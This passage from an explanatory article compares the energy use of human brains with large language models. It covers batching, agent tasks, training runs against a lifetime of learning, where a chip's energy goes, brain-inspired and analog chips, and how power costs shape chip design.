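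Failed attempts also use energy. If an agent succeeds half the time, each success takes, on average, twice the energy of an attempt. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, suggests measuring the energy per successful task and describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored. People who supervise agents still use their own brains, and a laptop like Hausfather's draws about 50 watts, more than twice as much as a brain.

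### One request or many

The same machine can be more or less efficient than a brain depending on how many requests it handles together. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a person's brain uses about 6 joules per spoken word. When the server that Luo and colleagues tested was answering many chat requests at once, it used 0.92 joules per token, or about 1.8 joules per word at two tokens a word, which is about a third of the brain's figure. When the same model worked on one mathematics problem at a time, it used 30 joules per token, or 60 per word, which is ten times the brain's figure.

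Batching, or handling requests together, saves energy because the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once and uses them for every request in the batch. If reading them takes k joules and the calculations for each request take m, then a batch of b requests uses m + k/b joules per request. But larger batches make each user wait longer. Olin-Ammentorp points out that a brain, which has only one user, responds quickly and efficiently without batching.

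The coding agent used 63 times as much energy per token as the busy chat server. If batching removed that whole difference, fixing a SWE-bench bug would take 13 Wh, the energy a brain uses in 40 minutes. Real savings would be smaller, because the agent also processes a growing record of its work and waits while programs run.

Batching also explains why comparisons of power can mislead. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* states that a conversation with a model such as ChatGPT takes at least 100 times as much power as a brain. A group of GPUs may well draw that much, but it can process many conversations at once and finish each answer sooner than a person would.

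### A lifetime of learning

Running a 20-watt brain for 30 years takes about 5.3 megawatt-hours (MWh), and running a whole body for that long takes about 26 MWh. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the energy used in the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 with the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If this means all their energy, at about 80 MWh each, the run took roughly 320 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Household electricity alone would come to only about 17 GWh, which is too little, because even at peak efficiency H100 chips would need about 100 GWh for the run's 5 × 10²⁶ operations if they used 16-bit numbers.

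The run used 320 GWh, as much energy as 60,000 brains use in 30 years. *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that brains learn over a lifetime with orders of magnitude less energy. Brains also need far less data. By an estimate in The Transmitter, GPT-4 was trained on dozens of terabytes of text, many orders of magnitude more than a toddler needs to learn to speak.

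But a company can train a model once and copy it, whereas every person has to learn separately. If 100 million people use the model, each person's share of the training energy is 3.2 kWh, or about a week of brain energy. With a billion users, roughly the number ChatGPT had in June 2026, the share would be 0.32 kWh. These figures cover only the final training run, which is part of the model's development. Ostrovsky reports that final runs make up less than a quarter of the research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies. At that ratio, each of 100 million users' full share would be more than 13 kWh, or about four weeks of brain energy.

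The undivided figure is the right measure of how efficiently a system learns, and the brain does far better on it. The divided figure measures the energy needed to supply trained intelligence to many people, where the model has a large advantage. But a user's share isn't equivalent to a person's education, because each user gets only part of the model's time. Companies also keep replacing their models, whereas a person can go on learning for decades.

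Some people would include evolution's computation in the brain's total, since a newborn brain starts with wiring rules that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Dividing the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ operations among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived gives 10³⁰ each, about 2,000 times the Grok 4 training run. This overstates each person's share, because the same search also produced every other animal. It also assigns none of evolution's computation to the models, though human brains designed the chips and wrote the text that the models learned from.

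The energy used by evolution doesn't belong on either side of a comparison between the energy needed to raise one more person and to run one more copy of a model, because neither requires evolution to happen again. It does belong in a comparison of ways to search for a mind, where the machine's side should also include the energy used for failed models and experiments.

### Where a chip's energy goes

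Arithmetic takes much less energy on a chip than moving data. Ho and colleagues give about 150 fJ for a 16-bit operation, 600 fJ for sending one bit across a chip, and 5,000 fJ for reading one bit from main memory. Reading a 16-bit number from main memory therefore takes more than 500 times as much energy as calculating with it.

For example, a model with 10 billion 8-bit parameters reads 80 billion bits to produce one token, which takes 0.4 joules. The 20 billion operations take about 0.003 joules, even at the energy rate for 16-bit operations. With a batch of 100 requests, each request's share of the reading energy falls to 0.004 joules. A synapse doesn't have to fetch its strength from elsewhere, because it stores it where it uses it.

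Hardware also uses energy while it waits. By the same figures, reading the parameters of the model that Luo and colleagues tested takes about 2 joules per token, but the whole server used 30 joules per token when it handled one request at a time. Fans, processors and power supplies kept running while the GPUs waited for data, and the GPUs accounted for only 55% to 59% of the server's energy. Limiting each GPU's power to 400 watts didn't slow the mathematics test, but limiting it to 300 watts made the test 3.1 times slower and raised the energy per token 2.5-fold, because the rest of the server stayed on for longer.

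Another reason for the gap is that digital chips must be exact. According to The Transmitter, up to 90% of spikes can fail to release transmitter at a synapse, whereas one wrong bit can crash a computer. Digital chips therefore use energy for clocks and for voltages high enough to keep every 0 distinct from every 1. They also need extra circuits to run many kinds of program. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can do per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs.

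Chips also calculate with numbers that hardly affect the answer, while most cells in the cortex are silent at any moment. Engineers have started to avoid some of these calculations. Google's models use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only the parts of the network that suit a prompt. Elsworth and colleagues report that this reduces computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100.

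### Chips modelled on brains

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's sparse signals by sending a message only when an artificial nerve cell fires. On Intel's Loihi 2, the measured gains for language models are modest. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) report preliminary results for a model with 370 million parameters, which ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy.

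Much larger savings have been shown mainly in simulations. In-memory chips store numbers in the circuits that multiply them. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux et al., 2025) calculates that such a chip could reduce the energy used for attention by a factor of up to 10,000. But attention is only one step in a language model. If it took a fifth of the model's energy, eliminating that use entirely would save 20%.

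Thermodynamic chips use the random motion of electrons to generate samples, whereas ordinary chips spend energy suppressing this noise. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič and colleagues (2025) project that such a chip would use about one ten-thousandth of the energy that GPUs use on a simple image task. That task is very different from the work of a large language model.

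Olin-Ammentorp thinks that engineers who copy the brain should focus less on making multiplication more efficient, which chipmakers are already doing quickly, and more on memory and continuous learning. At 4.7 bits per synapse, a brain stores between 59 and 590 terabytes. A Rubin chip has 0.288 terabytes of fast memory, and a rack of 72 chips has 20.7 terabytes, at most about a third of what one brain stores. By NVIDIA's figures for a whole data centre, the rack's share of the power is about 180 kilowatts, as much as 9,000 brains use.

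### Scarce food and purchased power

Brains and data centres face different pressures, so the best design for one could be a poor design for the other. An animal that regularly uses more energy than it eats will die. If its brain takes 20% of its energy, halving the brain's consumption saves 10% of its food. Under the earlier illustration's assumptions, that saving is 2,000 times the drift barrier.

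The owner of a chip can buy more power. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. If a new design halved the chip's energy use but made it 10% slower, the total cost would fall from $33,000 to $31,500, but each calculation would cost 6% more because the chip would do less work. A sensible buyer would therefore choose the faster chip, even though it uses more energy.

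Buyers have also used better efficiency to run more computation. Epoch AI reports that the power needed to train leading models has doubled every year, even though chips have become about 40% more efficient each year. An animal with a more efficient brain usually can't eat ten times as much to grow and run a larger one.

The difference shrinks when power becomes scarce. AI companies have struggled to connect to the electricity grid, and some have built their own gas turbines. If a data centre can't draw more than 100 megawatts, its owner can produce more tokens only by using less energy on each one. NVIDIA now advertises Rubin partly on its energy efficiency, promising up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation.
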